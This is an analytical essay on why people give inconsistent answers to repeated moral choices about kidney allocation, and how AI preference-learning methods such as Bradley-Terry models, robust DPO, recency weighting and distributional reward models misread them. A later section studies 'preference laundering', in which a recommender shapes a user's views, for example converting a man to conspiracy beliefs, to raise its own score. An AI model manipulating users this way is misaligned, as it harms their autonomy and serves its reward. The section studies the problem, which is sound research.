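The 153 also answered faster than the 55 people with unstable answers but stable models. That difference is hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled each person's response times to run from 0 for the fastest answer to 1 for the slowest. Suppose two people each need 3 seconds for their fastest case and 9 seconds for a typical one. If one takes 15 seconds for her slowest case and the other takes 63, their typical times become 0.5 and 0.1. The second person appears much faster, although both typically take 9 seconds. Keswani and colleagues removed extreme response times, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

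The models of the 55 people were stable, so these people probably weren't answering at random, but we can't tell from the models whether they deliberated or compared the patients imprecisely. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, since it is hard to tell why a particular person changed, even from several sessions of choices.

### Showing people their conflicting answers

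Researchers can also show people their conflicting choices and ask what they want to do about them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students, who chose between lotteries. The researchers first asked participants whether they wanted certain rules to choose for them. One rule, consistency, would always repeat a person's earlier choice between the same two lotteries.

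The participants then made their own choices. Afterward, they saw each conflict between those choices and the rules they had accepted. They could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was, and any of these decisions could affect their pay.

About 85% of participants wanted the consistency rule, and 46% of those broke it at least once, producing 52 conflicts. In 79% of the conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they changed nothing. In the rest, they changed their choices but also dropped the rule or still broke it. Nobody dropped the rule and kept their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret such revisions as corrections of mistakes.

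This seems to contradict the experiments with announced repetitions, in which most people who varied their answers said they did so deliberately. People who wanted to randomize may have rejected the consistency rule from the start, but only about 15% of participants rejected it. The way researchers present the conflict probably matters too, because people who have just endorsed a rule may think inconsistent choices break it, while others would consider them a reasonable hedge. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their design can't identify indifference or a preference for randomizing.

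To check whether people would accept any rule they were offered, the researchers also offered the opposite of each one. Only 5% wanted a rule that would always switch to the lottery they had rejected. But a test of a more complicated rule, on 500 people online, was less reassuring. Under this rule, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, should not change which one a person prefers. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite just as often. Some may have revised their choices out of confusion or a wish to comply.

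People may also leave a conflict unresolved because they are tired, rather than because they are happy with both answers. In a version of the laboratory experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that fatigue explains the increase.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball used a similar procedure in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020) and treated the reconsidered choices as a better guide to what people want. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) cautions that all such studies involve some "education" or "preaching", because the researchers explain a principle before or while people reconsider.

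With repeated kidney cases, researchers could leave out the principle, show the woman both of her answers without comment, and ask whether she wants to change either. Boerstler and colleagues used a pop-up window to ask people to confirm their current answer, but didn't show them an earlier one. Showing her real answers would be important, because many people in the choice blindness experiments defended an answer they never gave.

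If she changes Thursday's answer to A, she may be correcting a slip, or she may have had no preference and be forming one now. Her earlier answers and other people's revisions could help distinguish these possibilities. If she had picked A eight times in ten before the researchers showed her the conflict, and people like her nearly always revised toward their usual answer, that would suggest a stable preference with some noise. If people revised in either direction about equally often, they were probably settling the question for the first time. Researchers could repeat the case a few weeks later to see whether the revision lasted.

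### Letting people say that they are undecided

People can't show indecision when they are forced to choose, so another approach is to offer indecision as an answer. McElfresh and colleagues let people toss a coin to choose between two kidney patients, and wrote a formula for each possible reason for tossing it. The formulas assume that a person scores all three answers (A, B and the coin), that a random error shifts each score, and that the person picks the answer with the highest score.

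Suppose she tosses the coin when the patients are close. The patients' scores are then *u*(A) − *u*(B) and *u*(B) − *u*(A), and the coin's score is a fixed threshold, say 0.5. Suppose instead she tosses it when both patients seem deserving. Their scores are then *u*(A) and *u*(B), and the coin's score is twice the lower of those scores, minus a threshold of, say, 2. Two tied pairs are enough to show the difference between these rules.

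| Patients' scores | Chance of a coin toss, if closeness matters | Chance of a coin toss, if deservingness matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 and 2.6 | 45% | 48% |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 45% | 16% |

McElfresh and colleagues also fitted these rules to the answers of 132 people who had to pick a patient. Closeness still fit 26 of them best, but deservingness fit only one best, compared with 22 of the 106 people who used the coin. Either people abandon that rule when they have to choose, or the researchers were wrong about how people choose without a coin. Either way, forced choices don't reliably show why someone would rather not choose. The estimates for individuals are rough because the researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit the rules and 20 more to test them.

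"Flip a coin" is also ambiguous. The woman might pick it because she considers the claims equal, wants to give both patients a chance or doesn't want to be responsible. More specific options could help distinguish these reasons. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tried "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney" and "Both patients are too similar", but only with language models, which rarely chose any of them. In opinion research, Agerberg and Christensen let people say that their view was ambiguous in *Beyond Black and White*. They argue that unstable opinions naturally result from uncertainty and aren't a sign of incompetence.

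Researchers could present the same case several times, sometimes letting people say they are undecided and sometimes making them choose. If the woman often says she is undecided about the pair on which she reverses, her reversals are less likely to be careless slips. She could still be deliberating, comparing the two options imprecisely or lacking a preference.

Confidence ratings raise a similar problem. In *Measuring decision confidence*, Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024) had people choose between a lottery and various guaranteed payments. In separate tasks, people rated their confidence and set the odds that a computer would pick each option for them. The two measures were strongly correlated, typically at 0.86 to 0.89.

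Those correlations partly reflect the design, because the payments ranged from €0 to €10 and the lottery never paid more than €9. Almost anyone would favor the lottery over nothing and a sure €10 over the lottery, on either measure. The two measures also agreed in size, which is better evidence. People who were 70% confident in an option gave it odds of about 70% on average. When the researchers made the lottery more complicated, both measures moved toward 50%.

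Low confidence therefore often goes with a willingness to randomize, but it doesn't show that someone randomized when she had to choose. People who compare the options imprecisely or haven't formed a preference would also tend to report low confidence. Confidence ratings may be more useful when they are high. If the woman was certain on both days, she probably wasn't choosing at random, and it is more likely that she had a lasting change of mind or considered different things each time.

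### Why behavior alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Even a complete record of the woman's behavior would not show which of her answers was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system tries to infer what people want from what they do.

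They describe a person with two components. The *reward function*, *R*, gives a value to each action in each situation. The *planner*, *p*, turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π, where

*p*(*R*) = π

For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short: take a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior. The woman's two answers therefore fit all of these descriptions:

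| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The kidney to go to A | Correctly on Monday, mistakenly on Thursday |
| The kidney to go to B | Mistakenly on Monday, correctly on Thursday |
| A to get it on Monday and B on Thursday | Always correctly |
| B to get it on Monday and A on Thursday | Always the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | By giving these two answers regardless |

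More observations can't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The last three descriptions in the table need little more than a list of her answers and a brief instruction. A realistic description of a person is longer because it has to include when and how she goes wrong. Reversing both what she wants and how she pursues it also adds almost nothing to the length, so preferring simplicity doesn't even rule out that she always chooses the opposite of what she wants. This part of the argument is less conclusive than the proof, since program length depends on the programming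 language and the researchers argue only informally that realistic descriptions must be long.

They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. One familiar assumption, which underlies the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose better options more often. Under this assumption, a woman who picks A 60% of the time prefers A. But if she is randomizing on purpose, she may want exactly that 60:40 split.

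Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2019 attempt to use weaker assumptions. It starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment instead relies on the assumption that people choose better when they can see that their choices conflict with a rule they accept. This is plausible, but their data can't prove it, because revising a choice is also behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an older study in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. Recording more of the woman's choices would not resolve a disagreement between someone who follows her revision because they trust considered answers and someone who thinks first reactions are more honest.

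## What does an AI system learn from inconsistent answers?

Suppose a developer shows four women the same two kidney patients, A and B, 20 times, and each woman picks each patient ten times. Ida is indifferent between the patients. Nora has no view and clicks on either one. Ruth switches between two rules she can defend, favoring the patient who has waited longer on some days and the one who would gain more years of life on others. Clara was sure of A for the first ten answers, then changed her mind and has been sure of B ever since.

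A preference model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula can't distinguish the four women. Training sets *p*, the probability of picking A, to the value that makes the recorded answers most likely. Ten As and ten Bs have a likelihood of *p*¹⁰(1 − *p*)¹⁰ in any order, which is highest when *p* is ½. The log-odds are then ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, so the model gives the patients equal scores for each woman.

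| | Her 20 answers | Fitted gap in scores | Best forecast of her next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | In no order | 0 | Either, 50:50 |
| Nora | In no order | 0 | Either, 50:50 |
| Ruth | A or B, depending on the day's rule | 0 | A if she goes by waiting time today, otherwise B |
| Clara | Ten As, then ten Bs | 0 | B |

For Ida, the zero is correct. Boerstler and colleagues note that an indifferent person can have a stable strategy and still give varying answers. But they add that the patients are not indifferent, so a system that assists with real decisions should model when a person is indifferent. Otherwise the system could give the kidney to A every time because of a trivial difference in the fitted scores, such as 2.601 against 2.599.

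If patients A and B get the same score, the system is treating one dependent and two more years of waiting as worth exactly ten years of life. Nora never had such an exchange rate, but the system will apply it to other patients.

The fitted model turns Ruth's two rules into a compromise that she might reject. Suppose it gives 0.1 to each year gained, 0.5 to each year of waiting, and no weight to anything else. A and B both score 3.5, but a third patient who has waited four years and would gain 16 scores 3.6. Given all three patients, the system would choose the third. Ruth never would, because under one rule she chooses A, who has waited longest, and under the other she chooses B, who would gain most.

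Clara loses the most. She would now pick B every time, and the model gives her a 50% chance of picking A.

### The most informative answers are the least stable

Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out difficult cases. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to these cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line between two patients, and are also the ones people change most often.

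In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer is most informative when repeated answers are most likely to differ. Statisticians measure how much one answer reveals about the gap in scores by P(A) × P(B), and the chance that two answers differ is twice that product. In a close call the product is 0.25. When the gap is 4 it is about 0.018, so an answer to a close call is roughly 14 times as informative. An answer to an easy case reveals little because almost any set of weights would predict it.

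If her answers vary because of random error around a fixed gap, collecting more of them solves the problem, but slowly. After 20 evenly split answers, the margin of error on the gap is still about ±0.9, so her true chance of picking A could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. If her answers vary for another reason, as Nora's do, collecting more only narrows the margin of error around a meaningless number. A survey designed to ask the most informative questions will collect mostly unstable answers.

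### Prediction errors in the kidney data

Keswani and colleagues measured how well AI models predicted the answers of the people in the larger kidney study. For each participant, they trained two kinds of small neural network on 80% of that person's answers and tested them on the rest. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together.

In the individual models, the error rate for the least stable of the four groups was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group and 11 points higher than for the two groups in between. In the pooled model, the difference between the least and most stable groups was only 5 points, but the error rate was higher for every group. The gap narrowed because pooling increased errors most for people with consistent priorities of their own. The error rate rose 11 points more for the most stable group than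 for the least stable.

A high error rate doesn't show that a model has misunderstood someone. If a woman gives her usual answer 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time, and no model could do better without information about what makes her answers vary. Some of the 16 points must be error of this kind. The repeated cases may also add to the difference, because they made up a fifth of each session and a model can copy the earlier answers of a person with stable answers when the same case appears in the test.

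The trend over time is better evidence about the cause. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each session and tested it on all the later ones, in batches of ten questions. For the least stable group, error grew with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant in three of four tests and just short of significance in the fourth. In their regression for models trained on the first session, this group's error rose from about 27% after 10 further questions to 31% after 240, while the most stable group's rose from about 15% to 17%.

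If people had fixed priorities and a constant rate of slips, the error would not grow. So either some priorities shifted or people became more careless as the study went on. Researchers could check by training a model on the last session and testing it on the earlier ones. If priorities shifted, the error would also grow as the model was tested on earlier sessions, but if people became more careless, the early answers would be easier to predict. In either case, the growth is small compared with the difference between the groups, which was there from the start.

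### Does pooling cancel the inconsistency?

Many systems are meant to follow a population's views, and pooling many people's answers could cancel out their wavering. Boerstler and colleagues doubt that it always does. In the pair from the opening example, 52.9% of answers went to A, but average response stability was only 86.4%, so they hesitate to call A the popular choice. At that level of stability, if the same 52 people had answered once each, B would have won a majority roughly one time in four. With several thousand people, the wavering would almost cancel out, provided people were equally likely to waver in either direction.

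Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that removing inconsistent raters may change which requests are labeled harmful. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and labeled a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

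The 18.6% figure may be too high. The appendix counts 17 requests whose label flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters was used, and 11 when only the less consistent half was used. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the figure appears to combine the two counts. Removing only the less consistent raters would have flipped about 11%.

The flips also don't show that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme, compared with random sets of that person's scores. "Inconsistent" here therefore doesn't mean that someone rated the same request differently on two occasions. A rater who gives 95 to everything about animal cruelty counts as more consistent than one who gives 40 to a request about children teasing a stray cat and 95 to a graphic account of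 the cat's injuries, though the second rater may have read more carefully. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers themselves expect people to score those two requests differently.

There is also no independent record of how harmful each request was. Dropping half the raters made the labels stricter, which is an improvement only if the stricter raters were right. They may have been, if the others were careless. Someone who scores at random will average about 50, and so will look lenient on requests that most people consider very harmful. But the data don't show whether the dropped raters were careless or had different values, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering leads to better-trained models.

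### Correcting for flipped answers

Developers have several methods for training on inconsistent data, and each assumes a particular cause of the inconsistency. Many are variants of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between two outputs without building a separate preference model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula and treats every recorded choice as correct.

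*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) instead assumes that some answers are slips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the method. Suppose each answer has the same chance ε of being the opposite of what the person prefers. Training normally tries to reduce a penalty, L(A), which is large when the model disagrees with a recorded answer of A. The corrected penalty is

[(1 − ε) × L(A) − ε × L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

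If ε is 0.1, an answer of A counts 1.125 times for A and −0.125 times for B. Suppose a woman who prefers A gives ten answers, one of which is B by mistake. The total is 9 × 1.125 − 1 × 0.125 = 10 for A and 1 × 1.125 − 9 × 0.125 = 0 for B, so the model learns what it would have learned from ten correct answers.

The correction doesn't change the result for Ida, Nora, Ruth or Clara. With ten answers on each side, the totals stay at 10 and 10 for any ε below one half. At one half, the formula divides by zero because the answers carry no information about which side is right. The correction does harm if the woman gave B one answer in ten on purpose, to leave that patient a small chance, because training would remove that chance.

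The method needs a value for ε, which can't be estimated from a survey that asks each question only once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that values from 5% to 20% cover most real data. Repeated questions could provide an estimate. If every reversal were a slip, a reversal rate of 14% would correspond to an ε of about 8%. But a single rate fits the kidney data badly, because people departed from their usual choice far more often on contested cases than on easy ones.

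In its own tests, *Provably Robust DPO* did significantly better than ordinary DPO and label smoothing, a simpler fix that treats every answer as less certain during training. Newer methods try to identify unreliable answers. *PORT* (2026) describes some that filter out suspect answers and others that give them less weight. *CompassDPO* (2026) compared several methods after randomly flipping up to 30% of the answers in a safety dataset. All of them got worse as the flips increased. Corrections that treat every answer alike slowed the decline but still performed noticeably worse as flips increased. The paper's own method, which limits the influence of answers that conflict with what the model has learned so far, had the best results. However, the random flips were errors by design, while a real person's conflicting answer may be the first sign of a change of mind.

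### Giving recent answers more weight

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) assume instead that preferences really change and that standard methods wrongly treat the change as noise. Their method gives older answers less weight, multiplying the weight by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step back in time.

This approach suits Clara. If each of her answers is one step and γ is 0.9, her ten recent answers for B outweigh the older ones, and her estimated chance of picking B is 74%. If γ is 0.7, it is 97%.

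The same setting makes matters worse for Ida. When γ is 0.7, her last three answers carry about two-thirds of the total weight. If all three favor the same patient, which happens about a fifth of the time when ten As and ten Bs come in random order, the model gives her at least a 66% chance of picking that patient again. This will look like a new preference even though Ida has not changed.

Son and colleagues tested the method on artificial changes in preferences. In one experiment, the data shifted gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The method predicted the final answers more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard methods. When they switched suddenly from one automated judge to another shortly before the end of the data, its advantage reached 20 percentage points. When the preferences didn't change, the method did as well as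 ordinary DPO. None of these tests included people who waver and return to their first answer.

A later method, *PEARL* (2026), allows for only some people changing. In one test, the preferences of 75% of simulated users were reversed over three rounds of training and then held fixed. By the tenth round, PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a simpler method. The paper leaves out preferences that keep shifting, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a transition. That is true of Clara but not of Ruth, who may keep alternating for years.

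Choosing how fast to discount old answers is also partly a moral decision. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, describes it as a choice about which values to preserve and which to update. Setting a low γ amounts to deciding to count Clara's current view and disregard her earlier one.

### Predicting a range of scores

Ruth's answers depend on which rule she is using, and the data don't record that. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data. Their examples include who is answering and the day of the week.

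They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary Bradley–Terry training ranks options by how often they win comparisons, which can differ from ranking them by average score. Suppose Ruth scores A at 10 and B at 9 on six days in ten, and A at 2 and B at 10 on the other four. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but A's average score is 6.8 and B's is 9.4. Each answer shows which patient scored higher that day but not by how much, so no method can always recover the averages from comparisons alone.

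Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train models to predict a distribution of scores for each option. One version predicts an average and a spread, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. They tested both on choices between chatbot replies, where some people had picked the more helpful reply and others had picked the less harmful one. When trained on both sets of judgments, with no information about the two standards, the first version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context. The figure was 11% when it was trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 23% when it was trained only on the harmlessness ones.

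The extra information also made harmful replies easier to avoid. An ordinary model rated the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The figure fell to 13% when the researchers used the second version and judged each reply by the low end of its distribution. Its judgments of helpfulness remained almost as accurate.

These models still can't tell Ida and Ruth apart using 20 choices. If two patients have the same average score, the predicted split is 50:50 whatever the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each option, which record whether it passes a low and a high standard.

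In a kidney survey, people could say whether each patient's claim is at least moderate and whether it is strong. Suppose the cutoffs are 1 and 3 on the model's scale. If Ida calls A's claim at least moderate 84% of the time and strong 16% of the time, the average is 2 and the spread (standard deviation) is 1. If Ruth gives those answers 69% and 31% of the time, the average is also 2 but the spread is 2. Fang and colleagues took their labels from other AI models, so they have not shown that people would answer such questions reliably. Random answers like Nora's could also produce a wide spread.

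The shape of the distribution may help with that. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses models that can give an option's score distribution several separate peaks instead of one broad range. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that such peaks appear more often where human raters disagree strongly. Both papers are about disagreement between people, but one person with two rules might produce the same pattern, with high scores for A on some days and low scores on others. Clara's scores would also have two peaks, so the model would need the dates of her answers to tell that she has settled on B.

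## How should an AI system respond to each kind of inconsistency?

Some participants in the larger kidney study gave varied answers throughout and kept using many features. Keswani and colleagues propose two ways for an AI system to respond to them. If their preferences are still unformed, the system should keep presenting cases and follow the preferences they eventually settle on. If they favor weighing every case in full because the stakes are high, the system could follow their present preferences and point out where their answers conflict.

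The other explanations call for other responses, and each response does its own kind of damage when it is used for the wrong cause.

| Cause | Response | What goes wrong if the diagnosis is false |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or imprecise answers | Discount the careless answers and average the rest | The system erases a real conflict, a deliberate split or a change of mind |
| Unformed preference | Keep presenting cases and follow the settled view | The questions tire her, or create the view they seem to find |
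| Careful deliberation | Follow her present priorities and show her the conflict | The system treats slips as part of her view, or presses her to pick a side |
| Deliberate randomization | Hold an open lottery | A patient she considers less deserving wins by chance |
| Lasting change of mind | Follow the new view | The system mistakes a chance run of answers, or tiredness, for a change |

### Averaging, lotteries and new views

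Averaging works well when a person knows what she wants and only slips at random. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, proved this for an assistant that helps someone choose repeatedly between the same options. In each round, the person requests an option and the assistant chooses which one to supply. The person then sees how good the result is, but the assistant sees only her requests. If she requests the best option most often, the assistant can simply supply whatever she has requested most so far.

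With two options, if she requests the better one a share *f* of the time, the expected number of wrong choices is at most

1 / (√*f* − √(1 − *f*))²

however long the arrangement lasts. If *f* is 80%, the limit is 5. If *f* is 60%, it is about 50, so averaging is much slower to pay off in close calls. If she had been varying her requests on purpose, the same rule would defeat her aim, because the assistant would nearly always supply whichever option was ahead.

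If someone varies her answers on purpose, the system should ask her what odds she wants, state them openly and run a lottery with a random device. It can't infer the odds from her answers, since most of the students who asked for a mixture of two lotteries had not produced that mixture when choosing on their own. Unless the odds are stated openly, patients can't tell a fair chance from favoritism.

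A lottery is a poor response to noise. Suppose the woman picks A 80% of the time because A's claim seems stronger to her but she compares the patients imprecisely. A lottery with odds of 80 to 20 would repeat her mistakes by giving B the kidney one time in five. Following her usual answer would give A the kidney every time.

After a lasting change of mind, the system should follow the new view. Keswani and colleagues point out that an outdated model matters more here than in entertainment. When a system misses a doctor's move to a fairer policy, the mistake affects patients rather than just disappointing someone choosing a film.

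An outdated system might even pull people back toward their old views. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people who each had a personal assistant. Each assistant kept a running average of its user's past values and drew the user toward that average, while circumstances changed and people tried to adapt. For a single user, the lag behind steadily changing circumstances is proportional to

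(α + λ) / (λ*w*)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user adapts. In the default settings α and λ are both 0.1, which doubles the lag compared with no pull at all. After a sudden change, a stronger pull also made recovery slower, and faster updating made it quicker.

The model assumes that some set of values is best at each moment and that people do better the closer their values are to it, so falling behind is bad by assumption. But Clara, who switched permanently from A to B, may not have moved toward a better view. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. On that proposal, Clara's earlier preference for A would still count, to a degree that depends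 on the weights.

### Do more questions find a preference or create one?

Keswani and colleagues' first response is to keep presenting cases, which treats the woman as still learning what she wants. Chan and colleagues show why this differs from treating her choices as noisy. Suppose she can choose between a familiar option of moderate value and another that is better on average but sometimes disappoints. If the better option disappoints her early on, she requests the familiar one. An assistant that supplies her most frequent request then keeps giving her the familiar option, so neither she nor the assistant finds out that the other option was better.

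The researchers also tested the effect of wrong diagnoses on simulated people, who had 50 rounds to choose among four options that each gave one point or none. One kind of learner picked the option that had done best so far 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. An assistant trained to help this learner added 2.13 points to the total, while one trained for someone who already knew the best option and made mistakes only by slipping lowered it by 3.95. The opposite mistake was milder. The first assistant still added 0.24 points when it helped a person who already knew the best option, compared with 1.46 for the assistant trained for that person.

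That result seems to favor assuming, when the cause of the inconsistency is unclear, that a person is still learning. But an assistant trained for a different, more sophisticated kind of learner made the simulated person who already knew the best option 3.09 points worse off. A system therefore needs to know how someone learns. Chan and colleagues also used simple artificial learners, not people.

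A larger problem is that their learners see how each choice turns out, which people in a kidney survey never do. Another 100 cases may teach the woman little unless the system also tells her, for example, how long patients survive on dialysis or how her rule would treat other people. In their model, each option also has a fixed value for the learner to discover, but there may be no such value if the woman's preference is unformed.

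The system must also decide which cases to present. *Active learning* uses earlier answers to choose each new question, so as to learn as much as possible from few questions. In their earlier paper on the method, Keswani and colleagues simulated people who changed their priorities once during a survey of up to 50 questions. When patients had five features, the better of two active methods overtook random selection within about 20 questions, even after a complete change of priorities. When patients had ten features, both methods did no better than random selection after a complete change, and sometimes did worse, because they kept relying on answers that no longer applied.

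Developers could give the first answers less weight, but the researchers note that most such remedies require knowing in advance what kind of instability to expect.

Even well-chosen questions may change people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking about a preference affects how it forms. They cite research since the 1950s in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. Later work found this mostly where the original preference was weak or uncertain, as the woman's is. If she narrowly picks A on Monday, she may start to care more about waiting time because she picked A.

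By the 300th case, she might be confident in and happy with a rule that she holds partly because of the cases she saw first. The settled view would still be hers, but the system couldn't claim to have discovered it. The system should show her how the alternatives work before relying on her rule.

### Systems that influence the views they follow

A survey might shape the woman's view by accident, but a system that gains from shaping it is more worrying. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for cases where a system's objectives become part of the user's preferences through long interaction, so that the system seems to serve wishes it has produced.

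This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a system scores a point whenever the woman accepts its recommendation. While she has no settled view on close calls, it scores about half the time. If it always lists waiting time first and she comes to rely on that feature, it can soon predict her choices and score nearly every time. She will then approve of its recommendations, but she would also have approved if it had listed years of life gained first and taught her the opposite rule. Her approval therefore can't show that the influence was acceptable.

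Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first showing, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and each later showing scores +100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up his reactions as they occur gets the highest total by converting him.

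Judging everything by Bob's final view gives the system even more freedom, because his initial objection no longer counts. Judging everything by his first view is also flawed, because if he starts as a believer, the system would have to keep him one and win him back if he ever began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that every one either permits objectionable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful.

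Their analysis shows a gap in the advice to follow the preferences the woman eventually settles on. The advice is sound only if she settles on them through an acceptable process, and we can't tell from the preferences alone whether she did.

Kanwal and Tran suggest constraining the process. One condition is that a person looking back from the end should endorse what happened. By itself, this has the same flaw as following Bob's final view, so they also limit the system's influence. They measure influence as the gap between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed under some baseline, and they cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps.

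Suppose the weight the woman gives each year of waiting would have stayed at 0.20 over three sessions without the system, but with it rises to 0.22, 0.25 and 0.29. The gaps are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, which add up to 0.16. The third session would break both a cap of 0.05 on any one gap and a cap of 0.10 on the total.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to set the caps and baseline. The baseline is especially hard to choose for an unformed preference, because without the survey the woman might never have thought about kidneys. The caps also restrict good arguments as much as tricks. If she learns that long waits are more dangerous than she thought, a large and sudden change may be right. Kanwal and Tran partly address this by also requiring that the system not make her factual beliefs less accurate, but the system can still arrange accurate facts to favor one side.

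*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), about robots that adapt to their users, suggests that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. The first condition is hard to apply to someone who is still forming their goals, but the other two are easier to meet. The system can tell the woman that the order of the cases may affect her answers, and let her stop without having to give it a rule to follow.

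### Should the system point out the conflict?

The second response, pointing out the conflict, at least makes the AI system's influence visible. It can also be the quickest way to find a slip, such as a misread number.

This response is based on reflective equilibrium, the procedure of revising principles and judgments until they fit together. The philosopher John Rawls coined the term in his work on distributive justice. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) describes a wider version that adds scientific and philosophical background theories to give the judgments and principles independent support. A person goes back and forth between all three, adjusting any of them.

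The woman would begin by looking for a principle behind each of her two conflicting judgments. Giving the kidney to A fits the principle of helping whoever has waited longest, while giving it to B fits helping whoever would gain most. She might then ask why waiting matters. If it matters because jumping a queue is unfair, a two-year difference should count the same whether the patients have waited one and three years or three and five. If it matters because waiting is dangerous, the weight of the extra years depends on medical facts about dialysis. If she rejects one of these implications, she can revise the principle and return to A and B.

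She could end up favoring A, favoring B, or concluding that either patient may have the kidney. Reflective equilibrium requires her views to fit together, and the view that either choice is permissible fits with having made both. The method doesn't require her to name the same patient twice, so a system that keeps asking until she does is asking for too much.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares data such as people's rankings of AI outputs to the judgments that enter reflective equilibrium, and notes that these data are often unrefined. On that view, the woman's survey answers are a starting point, and a developer who only trains a model on them has skipped the steps that were supposed to justify relying on them.

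Pointing out a conflict can also pressure people into consistency they don't endorse. Most people who noticed repeated questions in the lottery experiments had tried to be consistent, and in one test people revised their choices to fit a rule as often as they did to fit its opposite. If the system tells the woman "You contradicted yourself," she may change an answer just to look consistent. A fairer display would show both answers without comment and give four replies equal prominence: A, B, either patient, or an equal chance for both.

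Developers could check for pressure by asking some people to reconsider without telling them that their answers conflicted. If those who saw the conflict chose a single patient more often, but wavered just as much as the others a month later, seeing it would have made their answers more consistent at the time without making their views more settled.

Reflection has limits as a standard too. The woman might reach one equilibrium if she starts from the queue and another if she starts from years of life, and a system that suggests principles to her influences where she ends up. Reflection also takes far longer than the 20 seconds or so that survey participants spend on a case. It makes most sense for the few judgments that many later decisions depend on, such as how to count a dependent.

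### Personal aids and public rules

Inconsistency that is harmless in a personal decision aid can be unfair in a public allocation rule. A decision aid helps one person apply her own view, and she can reject its advice. A public rule based on her judgments also applies to patients who never chose her as their judge.

Suppose 100 pairs of patients exactly like A and B come up over several years. If the woman decides every case and gives her usual answer 86% of the time, about 86 kidneys go to patients like A and 14 to patients like B, though nobody chose those odds. Some of the 14 may get kidneys because of the time of day or which side of the screen showed their details.

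Each of her decisions may have been rational, since the two claims may be incomparable. But a patient like B who was turned down on Monday can ask why another just like him got a kidney on Thursday. Saying that she was thinking more about years of life that day would explain the difference but not justify it. Patients with equal claims have an interest in being treated alike, whether or not the person deciding has made a mistake.

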